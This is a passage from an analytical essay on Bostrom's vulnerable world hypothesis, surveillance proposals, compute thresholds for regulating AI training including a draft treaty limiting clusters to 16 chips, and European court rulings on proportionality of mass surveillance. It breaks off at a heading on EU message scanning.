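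Bostrom estimates that persuading half of these people to change their minds would cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive a future technology will be. If it lets an average person kill at least a million people, the true figure might equally well be one million, ten million, 100 million, a billion or everyone, a range of about four tenfold steps. Halving the number of attackers prevents devastation only if causing it would take more than half of the original attackers but no more than all of them. This narrower range spans a factor of two, or about 0.3 of a tenfold step, and 0.3 divided by four is roughly 8%.

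### The High-tech Panopticon

Since deterrence and persuasion are not enough, Bostrom turns to preventive policing, which stops attackers while they are still preparing. He illustrates an extreme version with a vignette called the "High-tech Panopticon", named after an 18th-century prison design in which one guard could watch every cell.

In Bostrom's scenario, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and which objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the feed to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. People may take off their tags only in places that have enough sensors of their own. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide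 faces until they are needed for an investigation. Software and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom says he chose the Orwellian name to remind readers how people could use such a system.

The tags would make a monitor inside a graphics card unnecessary. Bostrom points out that the authorities would not have to break any encryption, because they could see whatever people typed and whatever appeared on their screens. This would include people running AI models offline at home.

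Bostrom writes that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world output. Whether this is right depends on how output is converted into dollars. World output is larger at purchasing-power parity than at market exchange rates, because purchasing-power parity adjusts for a dollar buying more in poorer countries.

| Year | Cost at $140 each | Share of output at market rates | Share at purchasing-power parity |
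|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 (7.7 billion people) | $1.08 trillion | 1.2% of about $88 trillion | 0.8% of about $135 trillion |
| 2025 (8.2 billion people) | $1.15 trillion | 1.0% of about $117 trillion | 0.6% of about $206 trillion |

Bostrom's claim was therefore true in 2019 at purchasing-power parity but not at market rates, where it is now borderline. Market rates are the better measure for cameras and chips, which cost much the same everywhere, while parity is better for the wages of local officers. The burden would also vary widely between countries. In a country with an output of $1,000 per person, $140 per person would be 14% of the economy.

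The $140 per person is not an estimate of the system's real cost. Suppose one officer were on duty for every 1,000 people, giving each post a budget of $140,000 a year. Filling a post day and night would take about five people, so salaries of $28,000 would use the whole budget and leave nothing for tags, data storage or computing. At that price, software would have to dismiss almost everything without human help. Bostrom adds that the system might still save money overall, because it could nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes.

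### What Bostrom does not claim

Bostrom calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He claims only that the hypothesis gives a reason for surveillance, which other reasons might outweigh, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

He repeated this in April 2019, after newspapers reported on his talk at the TED conference. He told Oxford's student newspaper, Cherwell, that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance", according to its article *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*. He said the paper observes that a general ability to survive black balls would require policing supported by mass surveillance. Futurism's *Big Brother* reported that he had told the TED audience such surveillance had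 "huge downsides and indeed massive risks".

Readers who take Bostrom for an advocate still have some grounds. In his list of policy implications, he says that a general defence against Type-1 black balls would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", in some scenarios before the dangerous invention appears. Within days of a new laboratory result being published, a blogger might explain how to misuse it, while a surveillance system would take years to build. Bostrom therefore suggests that a government could in theory build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. Because of this timing, the argument is relevant to governments now, even though nobody has found a black ball.

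Bostrom also supports much narrower measures that don't require monitoring anyone's computer. Governments could require background checks for staff in certain biology laboratories, and make biotechnology suppliers find out who their customers are. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that fewer people would own machines that do it. Bostrom warns that such controls protect against only some dangers, and perhaps only temporarily, but he thinks it might be prudent to start with them.

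### Whether surveillance would bring lasting tyranny

A government that could stop every attack while it was being planned could stop every rebellion in the same way. It could also punish people for unpopular opinions, or make them too cautious to express any. Bostrom raises these dangers himself and calls a surveillance system on standby "turnkey totalitarianism".

Bostrom has two replies to the objection that preventive surveillance would make tyranny more likely. A system that well-meaning people built carefully in calm times might keep a frightened government from building a worse one after an attack. And even if surveillance did make tyranny more likely overall, the protection might be worth that risk.

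The second reply depends on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose the risk of a Type-1 disaster this century is 2% and universal surveillance would halve it, removing one percentage point of risk. If surveillance also created a 3% risk of a permanent world tyranny, and that were just as bad as the disaster, building the system would be a mistake. If the risk of disaster were 20%, the system would remove ten points, and the same risk of tyranny would be worth taking. Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, weighed the costs and benefits under several assumptions and concluded that universal surveillance is not a good idea as things stand.

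The scientist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, asks whether someone could design "provably beneficial surveillance" that protects liberty. By "provably" he means with very strong guarantees, not a mathematical proof about society. He observes that Apple knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about a typical citizen, yet seems to do individuals little harm. This is surely partly because Apple cannot imprison anyone and its customers can leave, limits that a government's system would not have. Nielsen's better evidence is that most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, so designers have not yet tried many obvious safeguards. But he does not have a design that a government could rely on.

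Tyranny might also create more people who want to destroy the world. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković names this idea after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye Wenjie sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity and invites an alien invasion. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which surveillance leads to oppression, oppression radicalises more people, and the government responds with more surveillance. He recommends resisting totalitarian movements and deradicalising the people they have damaged.

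His main example is fictional, and he doesn't estimate how large the effect would be. On Bostrom's assumptions, it might not change the risk very much. If halving the apocalyptic residual cuts Type-1 risk by about 8%, doubling it should raise the risk by a similar amount. A surveillance system that stopped most attacks would still reduce the risk overall, but one that stopped few would oppress people and make the world more dangerous.

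### Whether vaccines could do the job instead

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok (2022), in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, argues that other inventions can protect people from a black ball. For instance, a society could counter an engineered virus with cheap vaccines, better masks or improvements to the human immune system. Slowing research would delay these defences too. He reasons that if every dangerous technology has an antidote, drawing many balls from the urn at once is safer because the antidote is more likely to arrive in time.

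A commenter on the essay replied that this misses what a Type-1 vulnerability is. By definition, such a technology devastates civilisation unless the world changes, so anyone who assumes that one exists has already assumed that masks won't be enough. Tabarrok answered that this definition makes the need for surveillance trivially true. Both have a point, because the definition guarantees that ordinary defences fail but doesn't settle whether any real virus or AI model fits it.

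Another commenter pointed out that discovering a vaccine is not the same as vaccinating people. An attacker may need to release a virus only once, in one place, while defenders have to make and distribute billions of doses worldwide. Tabarrok replied that a defence counts as an antidote only if it is cheap and powerful enough. This definition makes his argument hold but weakens his advice, because faster research does not ensure that defences will be cheap enough or arrive soon enough.

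Bostrom accepts that a protective technology can end a period of vulnerability, and he wants researchers to develop defences before the weapons they defend against. He doubts that this will always be possible, since nobody has found a good defence against nuclear explosions. The prospects are better in biology, where clean indoor air and fast vaccine production would protect people against both natural epidemics and attacks, without anyone having to read their conversations. A government that had neglected such defences would find it hard to argue that it needed to watch everyone.

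### Whether the watchers would be dangerous themselves

With one officer on duty for every 1,000 people, the panopticon would employ about 41 million officers. If one in a million belonged to the apocalyptic residual, about 41 members of that group would know how the system worked and what it missed. The number might be higher, because anyone planning an attack would have a good reason to apply for the job.

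Bostrom suggests ways to limit what one officer could do. The software might send an anonymous video to 100 random citizens and pass it to the authorities only if at least ten found it suspicious. Or the system might require permission from several independent groups, each seeing only what it needed. Such rules would make it much harder for a lone officer to misuse the system, but they would offer less protection against a government that could rewrite them.

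Tabarrok is more worried about governments. He notes that states have caused many of the deadliest events in history, including the Khmer Rouge's killing of nearly a fifth of Cambodia's population. A world government would have to hold on to power to do its job, so it would have reasons to crush dissent and develop dangerous weapons before anyone else could. Bostrom gives this some support by suggesting that a global institution might keep nuclear weapons after states had given theirs up, in case one of them tried to build more. Tabarrok concludes that the panopticon would probably increase the risk of catastrophe, which would make it a bad choice even for someone who cared only about reducing that risk.

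Commenters objected that Tabarrok treats Bostrom's analysis as a plan. Bostrom does say that no state could be allowed to refuse surveillance, but only when discussing a germ that could kill billions after a single misuse. Tabarrok admitted to some loose wording but stood by his conclusion. One critic added that surveillance could be temporary and cover only certain activities, and so would not need an all-powerful world state. But by Bostrom's account, partial measures like these would not protect against every black ball.

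In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) make a related criticism from international relations. They distinguish a threat, which has a direct path to harm, from a risk, a condition that makes later harm possible. A government can finish dealing with a threat, but the conditions for future harm are everywhere, so security measures against them have no natural limit. They also fear that powerful states would present their own interests as those of humanity.

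Ćirković thinks that Hobson and Corry misunderstand Bostrom, whose measures grow only in proportion to the danger. Bostrom also limits the purpose of surveillance to preventing acts that almost everyone strongly opposes. But that limit exists only in his argument, and a government with the surveillance equipment could ignore it. Bostrom says that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, one dominant superpower could impose the necessary measures on everyone else. He is not recommending this, but it is close to what Hobson and Corry fear.

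### Whether anyone can test the hypothesis

Nielsen points out that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it is about all the technologies people might ever invent and the defences and institutions that would exist at the time. A century without disaster would not refute it, and even a disaster would not show that the outcome had been nearly inevitable.

Nielsen still takes the vulnerable world hypothesis seriously, because experts have overlooked enormous dangers before. Admiral William Leahy, a senior American officer in the Second World War, said, speaking as an expert on explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen calls the rival view the Friendly World Hypothesis: technologies that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely, even without stronger policing. He thinks most people who work in technology assume this without arguing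 for it.

Ćirković wants researchers to map how technologies depend on one another so that they can find the black balls before drawing them from the urn. This would make the hypothesis easier to assess, but a map of the most dangerous possible inventions would also be very useful to the apocalyptic residual. Nielsen warns that for some technologies, knowing what to look for may be almost enough to create them.

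Nobody can test the hypothesis, but that is not a good reason to ignore it, since waiting for proof might mean waiting for the disaster. The lack of a test does limit what the hypothesis can justify. The judge who blocked the hydrogen bomb article in 1979 compared how bad two mistakes would be without asking how likely each was, and someone who reasons from an unknown black ball can do the same. The possibility that some future invention will be catastrophic does not show that a graphics card is dangerous today. To show that, a government would need evidence about particular models, which researchers can test.

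### When a home AI model would be a Type-1 vulnerability

An AI model on a home computer would meet Bostrom's definition only if several things were true together:

- The model gives attackers essential help that they could not easily get elsewhere.
- Attackers can do the rest of the work with materials and equipment that are easy to obtain.
- Their attacks would together kill more than a billion people or halve world output for over a decade.
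- Police, vaccines and other existing defences would almost certainly fail to prevent this.

People can already easily download capable models and remove the training that makes them refuse dangerous requests, but that alone does not satisfy any of these conditions.

Bostrom offers two cases that help locate the threshold for a vulnerable world. In both, five semi-skilled people work for a year. If they produce one bulky nuclear device, the world might not be vulnerable in his sense, because most cities would probably survive. The world would be vulnerable if they could instead produce a germ that could kill billions after a single release, since one group somewhere would probably succeed within a few years. A model that gave many small groups the ability to make such a germ would be a Type-1 vulnerability even if making it took a lot of work.

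Suppose an attack has five steps and an untrained person has a 10% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all five is one in 100,000. If a model raised the chance to 90% for two of the steps, the overall chance would be about 81 times higher, though still less than one in 1,000. If 8,200 people tried, the expected number of successes would rise from 0.08 to nearly seven. Seven attacks that killed 150,000 people each would be terrible crimes but would fall far below Bostrom's threshold, while a single success with a germ that could kill billions would be enough to reach it.

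### The physical steps that remain

A language model can produce text about a weapon, but not the weapon itself. Even a perfect explanation of how to design a nuclear bomb would leave the main obstacle to building one, which is getting the material. Nielsen recalls that Ted Taylor, a leading American weapons designer, thought a crude bomb would be alarmingly simple to make for someone who already had plutonium. But nobody knows an easy way to produce plutonium, and governments control its distribution under the non-proliferation treaty.

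AI might weaken the obstacle by helping people produce the material or hide the work. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) simulates a race between technologies that help countries acquire nuclear weapons and technologies that help inspectors detect them. Progress in the acquisition technologies levels off in its "Limited AI" scenario, while rapid progress removes key constraints on making the weapons in its "Transformative AI" scenario. The simulations show how uncertain the future is, but they are not evidence that a model can do this now. Even in the second scenario, someone would have to build and run a facility.

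Biology is more worrying because the equipment is smaller and living things reproduce. An attacker would still have to obtain a dangerous organism or the means to make one, keep it alive, produce enough of it and release it effectively, without dying or attracting attention. Written instructions don't give an attacker practical laboratory skills. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, had money, laboratories and trained scientists, yet its attempts at biological attacks failed. An AI model might have helped the cult find its mistakes, so its failure is less reassuring than it once was. Each physical step also gives suppliers, colleagues or police a chance to notice something, and officials can guard many of these steps without inspecting home computers.

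Cyberattacks need no special materials, because a model running as an agent can act directly through its owner's internet connection. But Bostrom's threshold would be hard to reach, because the damage would have to keep world output below half its former level for over ten years while engineers everywhere tried to repair it. Shutting down hospitals or power stations for a week would not be enough. Many attackers acting at once might do far more harm than one, but defenders could also use AI to find and fix the weaknesses that attackers exploit.

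If a home model became a Type-1 vulnerability, monitoring home computers might not be enough. In the easy-bomb story, the instructions would fit on a sheet of paper. Once one person had shared them, everyone else could make a bomb without using a model, so a monitor in a graphics card wouldn't detect them. Such a monitor would be more useful if attackers needed the model's advice throughout months of laboratory work, but those months would also give other people more opportunities to catch the attackers.

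## Whether rules for data centres would come to cover personal machines

The bills before Congress apply to large companies, and the thresholds in existing AI laws are far above what any home computer can reach. The slippery-slope objection is that such limits cannot stay where they are. Developers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less computing power, so a fixed threshold misses increasingly capable models each year. If a government lowers the threshold to keep up, the rule reaches smaller companies, then universities, and eventually people with a few graphics cards.

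Doctorow expected legislators to add new rules when old ones failed. This objection is harder to answer than his, because even a rule that everyone obeys would need tightening as algorithms improve.

### A threshold that is already moving

California's law on frontier AI applies above 10^26 training operations. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. His colleague Sam McCandlish said a rule based only on 10^26 could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported the California law, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers.

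That tenfold cut took less than a year, but it would not affect anyone at home. A graphics card would still need centuries to perform 10^25 operations, and its owner is not a large developer. A legislature can keep lowering the compute threshold without reaching individuals, as long as the rule also applies only to companies above a certain size.

Kaplan also discusses a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before developers refine it. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed that laboratories use it to set voluntary limits for themselves. A limit on loss would still cover a model whose developer trained it efficiently. But if a government made such a limit law, the limit would apply equally to a model someone trained in a bedroom, because loss doesn't depend on the size of the computer.

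### Five years of sixfold gains

How fast a threshold would have to fall depends on how quickly algorithms improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

C = k log F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is the number of operations in its training, k is how much capability extra computing buys, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three families from Meta, each trained with one recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To keep C the same while b rises by that much, log F has to fall by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77. The operations needed therefore fall by a factor of e^1.77, which is roughly six, every year.

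A sixfold yearly gain compounds to a factor of 7,776 over five years. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would then take about 1.3 × 10^22. A card sustaining 10^14 operations a second performs about 3 × 10^21 in a year.

| Years from now | Operations needed | Time on one card |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,300 years |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 880 years |
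| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 years |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10^22 | 24 years |
| 5 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 4 years |
| 6 | 2.1 × 10^21 | 8 months |

A faster card would shorten these times. At 10^15 operations a second, the five-year figure would be about five months.

### Where the arithmetic may fail

The estimate of a sixfold gain a year is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from 1, meaning no progress, to 50, mainly because k differed across their three model families. Some of the same researchers had earlier estimated a threefold gain a year. At that rate, it would take about nine and a half years, instead of just under six, before one card could do the job in a year. At 50, it would take less than three.

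The table also assumes the rate stays constant. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from an outside evaluation of Anthropic that the company's progress has probably already reached twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. If each sixfold gain took six months instead of a year, the six years in the table would shrink to three.

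The figures at the bottom of the table are probably wrong in the other direction. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones, and that some make small runs worse. In his invented example, a method cuts the computation needed by a factor of four at 10^25 operations but only 1.1 at 10^20. Ho and colleagues assumed the same rate at every scale because they had too little data to test this. Gains that companies measure in their data centres may therefore be smaller on personal machines.

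Memory is another obstacle, which is not included in the table. Ordinary training methods need about 16 bytes of memory for each weight, compared with half a byte to run a compressed model, so a card with 32 gigabytes could train a model of about two billion weights. By the usual rules of thumb, a run of 1.3 × 10^22 operations suits a model of about ten billion weights, which would need 160 gigabytes. The owner could train a smaller model on more text, which would produce a weaker model, or move part of the work to the computer's ordinary memory, which would take longer. The owner would also need to know the best methods, many of which companies keep secret.

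Few people would spend years training a model at home when they could download one. The table is more relevant to someone with a few dozen chips, who could train a dangerous model and publish the weights for others to run.

### A draft treaty with a limit of 16 chips

Some proposals would control chips much more strictly than any current bill. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a worldwide system to block training runs above a critical threshold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that thinks superhuman AI would probably cause human extinction, has drafted a treaty. The draft provides for a coalition led by the United States and China, and appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

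| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Monitoring, and approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Ban |
| Owning a cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s | Only in a monitored facility |

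Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that these chips could perform 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years for 10^24, so breaking the training ban would be impractical for an unmonitored owner.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says the draft's thresholds are meant to exclude "most household and personal use". It estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so someone would need roughly 50 to 160 ordinary machines to exceed the limit. Scher and colleagues add that nobody would exceed it by accident with a few old games consoles. A well-funded university laboratory might exceed the limit, and could then have to move its chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely.

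But the exemption depends on numbers that officials can change. The draft counts capacity, whatever a chip was designed for, so enough gaming cards in one place would qualify as a cluster. Scher and colleagues say that the limit might have to fall to eight H100s. Without a vote in any national legislature, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower it immediately for 30 days in an emergency, and the change could stay in force after that only if the United States and China agreed.

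The draft's own reasoning also supports the slippery-slope objection. Scher and colleagues say that, at the older estimate of threefold yearly progress, the size of cluster that needs monitoring would shrink threefold each year. Starting from 16 H100s, it would fall below a single H100 in about two and a half years and reach the level of a home computer in roughly three and a half to four and a half. At sixfold progress, it would reach that level in two to three years. They accept that ordinary computers "would eventually become dangerous" on this path, and doubt that anyone could monitor them. They write that doing so is "certainly not morally desirable" even if it is possible.

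Scher and colleagues propose to stop this progress with a treaty that would control or ban research into methods that greatly reduce the computing needed for powerful general AI, into more efficient AI chips, and into spreading training across many sites. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers.

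Restricting research into efficient training methods would spare hundreds of millions of computer owners and affect a much smaller group of scientists. However, publishing a research paper has a stronger claim to First Amendment protection than running a model does. MIRI cites the US law that treats nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment someone creates it. The government used that law against the magazine *The Progressive* in 1979, but the secret got out anyway, and an efficient training method would be at least as hard to contain. If one leaked, governments would again have to choose between monitoring small machines and accepting the risk.

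### How monitoring might widen

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier MIRI report by Scher and Thiergart (2024), describes other ways that monitoring could expand. Scher and Thiergart ask how countries could check that nobody was secretly conducting a large training run. Inspectors would like to ignore sites too small for such a run, but several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a model together. Scher and Thiergart therefore think it may be necessary to monitor "even relatively small data centers". A site with 5,000 chips would still have far more computing power than a home.

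They also expect that agreements may one day have to cover inference and the further training of finished models, which would bring monitoring much closer to home users. They call monitoring inference difficult because inspectors would have to know about every copy of a model. They see promise in keeping the weights inside a secure data centre and watching it closely. This would not work for an open-weight model, because its developer has already released the weights. A government would have to monitor home computers to cover all inference with such a model.

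Scher and Thiergart look for verification methods that reveal little. For example, inspectors could give a group of 128 chips fast connections to one another but slow ones to the outside, so that the chips could be used to answer users' questions but not to join a larger training run. Nobody would need to read the users' data. In the later draft treaty, Scher and colleagues admit more openly that verification could leak sensitive information, and that controlling inference would take "more invasive measures" than controlling training.

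Small clusters are hard to find, which has so far protected their owners. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. An inspection system would therefore become very expensive long before it reached homes.

Reporting mechanisms inside chips would remove much of the expense of monitoring personal machines. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that AI hardware report directly to an international agency how much computation it performs, and that the agency oversee both training and running models. If every data-centre chip already had such a mechanism, a government could extend it to gaming cards by changing what manufacturers must install. People who want the rules to stop at data centres therefore have a reason to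 prefer inspections, even where a built-in monitor would be cheaper.

### Whether older models stay dangerous

A common reply to the slippery-slope objection is that by the time someone can train today's best model at home, companies, hospitals and police will have much better ones. If a model is dangerous only when it outmatches the models that defenders use, a government could raise its threshold as the best models improve and leave home computers alone.

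Suppose algorithms improve sixfold a year for everyone, and leading companies also use four times as much computing power each year. After five years, the companies' lead in computing power over someone with the same home card would have grown 1,024-fold, which is the figure the reply relies on. The objection relies on the fact that this person could also train a model that would take 7,776 times as much computing with today's algorithms. Anthropic's disclosure somewhat weakens the reply, because if the frontier advances mainly through better algorithms, companies keep less of their lead once those algorithms spread.

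How much relative capability matters depends on the harm. It matters a lot in computer security, because a software company with the newest model can find and fix a flaw before an attacker with an older one discovers it. But a hospital that installs the fix six months late is vulnerable in the meantime. Scher and colleagues expect a period when AI can attack important systems before their owners have secured them all.

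A model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen remains dangerous after companies release better models, because human bodies don't become more resistant with each release. Better models reduce the danger only if people use them to build and distribute defences such as vaccines. Buterin has argued for investing heavily in such defences. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are pessimistic about relying on this approach, because some technologies, including biological weapons, look much easier to use than to defend against.

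Defenders might still get some warning. If developers kept publishing model weights, home computers could probably run a model similar to a frontier model six months to two years after the frontier model appeared, long before they could train one. That delay might be long enough to develop a vaccine, but probably not to improve the ventilation in most buildings.

A harm of this kind would create pressure to control home computers. But the immediate danger would come from people running a downloaded model, and lowering a training threshold would not stop them. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can feasibly stop people from using weights already released. A government would do better to test such models before release and keep dangerous weights private while only a few companies could train them.

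In that situation, strict rules for data centres would reduce the need to monitor homes, the opposite of what the slippery-slope objection predicts. This would hold only while training a dangerous model still required a data centre. If the danger began at the level of today's models trained with 10^26 operations, small clusters could reach it well before home computers did. If training efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, sixteen H100s could match such a run in about 11 months three years from now, and in nine days two years after that.

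## How courts test whether a restriction is proportionate

A government that extended its monitoring from data centres to small clusters or home computers would have to defend the measure in court. American judges would first choose a level of scrutiny. Judges in Canada and most of Europe would use a proportionality test, which asks four questions about almost any restriction on a right:

- Legitimate aim: is the goal important enough to justify limiting a right?
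- Suitability: does the measure help to achieve the goal?
- Necessity: would a less intrusive measure achieve it about as well?
- Fair balance: do the benefits outweigh the harm to people's rights?

A measure has to pass on all four.

### Canada's Oakes case

The Supreme Court of Canada set out its version of the test in *R. v. Oakes* (1986). Police had found David Oakes with eight one-gram vials of hashish oil and about $620 in cash. He said the oil was for his own use. But Canada's drug law required courts to presume that anyone who possessed an illegal drug meant to sell it, and an accused who couldn't prove otherwise could get life in prison.

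The Court held that this rule violated the presumption of innocence. Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms permits "reasonable limits" on rights, so the Court then had to decide whether the government could justify the violation. Fighting the drug trade was clearly a legitimate aim, but the rule failed the suitability test because possessing a small amount of a drug is poor evidence that someone is a dealer.

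Few laws fail this early, since most do at least something towards their goal. Canadian governments have more often lost on necessity. In *Oakes*, the Court also put the burden of proof on the government and said that the more harm a measure does, the more important its goal must be.

### The essence of a right in EU law

Under Article 52(1) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a law that limits a right must define the limit clearly, serve a general interest or protect other people's rights, and be necessary and proportionate. It must also respect the "essence" of the right. A measure that destroys the essence is unlawful whatever its benefits, so judges do not weigh them.

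The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, applied this rule to private messages in *Schrems* (2015), a case about Facebook's transfer of Europeans' data to the United States. It held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of electronic communications compromises the essence of the right to private life. Courts seldom rely on the rule, partly because nobody has a precise way to tell where the essence of a right begins, and they usually decide cases on necessity or fair balance instead.

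### How strict scrutiny differs

Strict scrutiny, the toughest American test, has much in common with the proportionality test. It requires a compelling interest, which is a more demanding version of a legitimate aim, and narrow tailoring, which combines suitability with necessity. But American judges apply strict scrutiny only to certain laws, such as those that restrict speech because of its content. European judges ask the four questions about any limit on a Charter right, and apply them more strictly when the limit is more serious.

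Strict scrutiny also lacks a separate step for fair balance. Suppose that opening every letter in the country were the only way to prevent one murder a year. Preventing murder is a compelling interest and nothing less intrusive would work, so the programme could formally pass. A European court could accept both points and still reject the programme, because saving one life a year does not justify reading everyone's mail. An American judge would probably strike it down for some other reason. American courts do weigh benefits against harms when they decide whether a search was reasonable, as they did with Naperville's smart meters.

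### Records of everyone's calls

After the Madrid and London bombings of 2004 and 2005, the EU passed a directive that made phone and internet companies keep traffic and location data on all their customers for six months to two years. The data showed whom people had contacted, when and from where, but not what they had said. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice declared the directive invalid.

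The judges accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim and that the measure was suitable. Opponents had pointed out that criminals could communicate anonymously or use services the directive did not cover, but the judges replied that this only made the measure less effective. The argument that determined people can evade a measure will therefore rarely persuade a court that it is unsuitable, although it reduces the benefit that the court later weighs. The judges also found that the EU had not affected the essence of the right to privacy, because nobody was storing the content of messages.

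The directive failed the necessity test. It covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with no connection to any crime, and made no exception for those with a duty of confidentiality, such as lawyers. It did not require a court or other independent body to approve access to the data. It also set the same range of storage periods for all the data, regardless of how useful each kind was likely to be.

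The Court of Justice went further in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020). France required companies to keep everyone's traffic and location records and to run software over them to look for patterns that the authorities associated with terrorism. The court held that a state may do this only while it faces a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable", and only for as long as strictly necessary. A court or independent body must be able to check that the threat is real.

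The judges decided the case on fair balance, and in particular on how serious the aim was. They distinguished threats that could destabilise a country or directly endanger its population from ordinary crime, and held that even very serious crime could not justify screening everyone. By requiring evidence of a threat, they also considered how likely the harm was, which the judge in the hydrogen bomb case had not done.

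The ruling still lets governments keep data on particular groups of people or particular places if objective evidence connects them with serious crime. Governments may also require companies to keep the names of all their customers and the internet addresses assigned to them, because this information reveals little about anyone's private life.

The time limit has proved weaker than it looks, because governments can renew an emergency measure indefinitely if the threat never ends. In 2021 France's highest administrative court accepted that terrorism was a serious enough threat to justify keeping everyone's data, as long as the government regularly reviewed the situation. The government then ordered companies to keep the data for a year and has renewed the order since.

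### Bulk interception in Britain

The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, is separate from the EU and applies the European Convention on Human Rights. It asks whether an intrusion into private life is "necessary in a democratic society", which involves much the same four questions.

In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), privacy groups challenged a programme that Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, had revealed. British intelligence tapped undersea internet cables, used search terms to pick out communications of interest, and passed some to analysts. The judges unanimously held that the programme violated the right to privacy. But they voted 12 to 5 to uphold the rules under which Britain asked foreign agencies for intercepted material, according to the court's press release, *UK surveillance regime* (2021).

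The Strasbourg court ruled against Britain over its safeguards, not over bulk interception as such. As the barrister Julian Milford explains in a commentary on the ruling (Milford, 2021), states have wide freedom to decide what kind of interception they need but much less freedom over the safeguards. In Britain, a government minister approved the warrants, when someone independent should have done so. Warrant applications did not describe the categories of search terms, and analysts could search for a named person without separate internal approval.

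The two European courts disagree about when the intrusion becomes serious. The Strasbourg court reasoned that it grows in stages, from slight when software collects and discards messages to severe when an analyst reads them. The Court of Justice treats automated screening of everyone as particularly serious even if no human ever sees the results. A government defending a monitoring program would prefer the Strasbourg approach, because it could point out that people would read almost none of what its software screened.

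### Weakening encryption for everyone

In July 2017 Russia's security service ordered the messaging company Telegram to help it decrypt the messages of six users it suspected of terrorism, citing a court decision for each. All six had switched on "secret chats", which use end-to-end encryption, so only the sender and recipient can read the messages. Telegram said it could not comply without creating a backdoor that would weaken encryption for all users. A Russian court fined the company, and another ordered internet providers to block the app.

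Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user who was not one of the six, challenged the order with 34 other people. Russian judges dismissed the complaint, saying the order did not affect the people who had brought it. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the Strasbourg court disagreed and examined the laws behind the order. These laws required companies to store the content of all messages for six months and the data about them for a year, give the security services access, and hand over whatever was needed for decryption.

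The judges accepted that Russia was pursuing legitimate aims, including national security. They held that the decryption duty was disproportionate because it risked forcing companies to weaken encryption for every user, including people who posed no threat, even though the original order concerned only six people. Criminals could exploit the same weakness, and the authorities had other ways to investigate suspects.

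The security services also had direct remote access to the stored messages without having to show anyone a warrant, so the court found that the laws impaired the very essence of the right to private life.

*Podchasov* is a strong precedent against requiring a security weakness that would affect every user, but the Russian government made the case easier to decide. It offered no evidence against Telegram's claim that nobody could decrypt the six accounts without endangering the others, so the court accepted it. A government with a credible way to reach only one suspect's messages might win. The ruling also had little effect in Russia, which had left the Convention in 2022.

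### The EU plan to scan private messages

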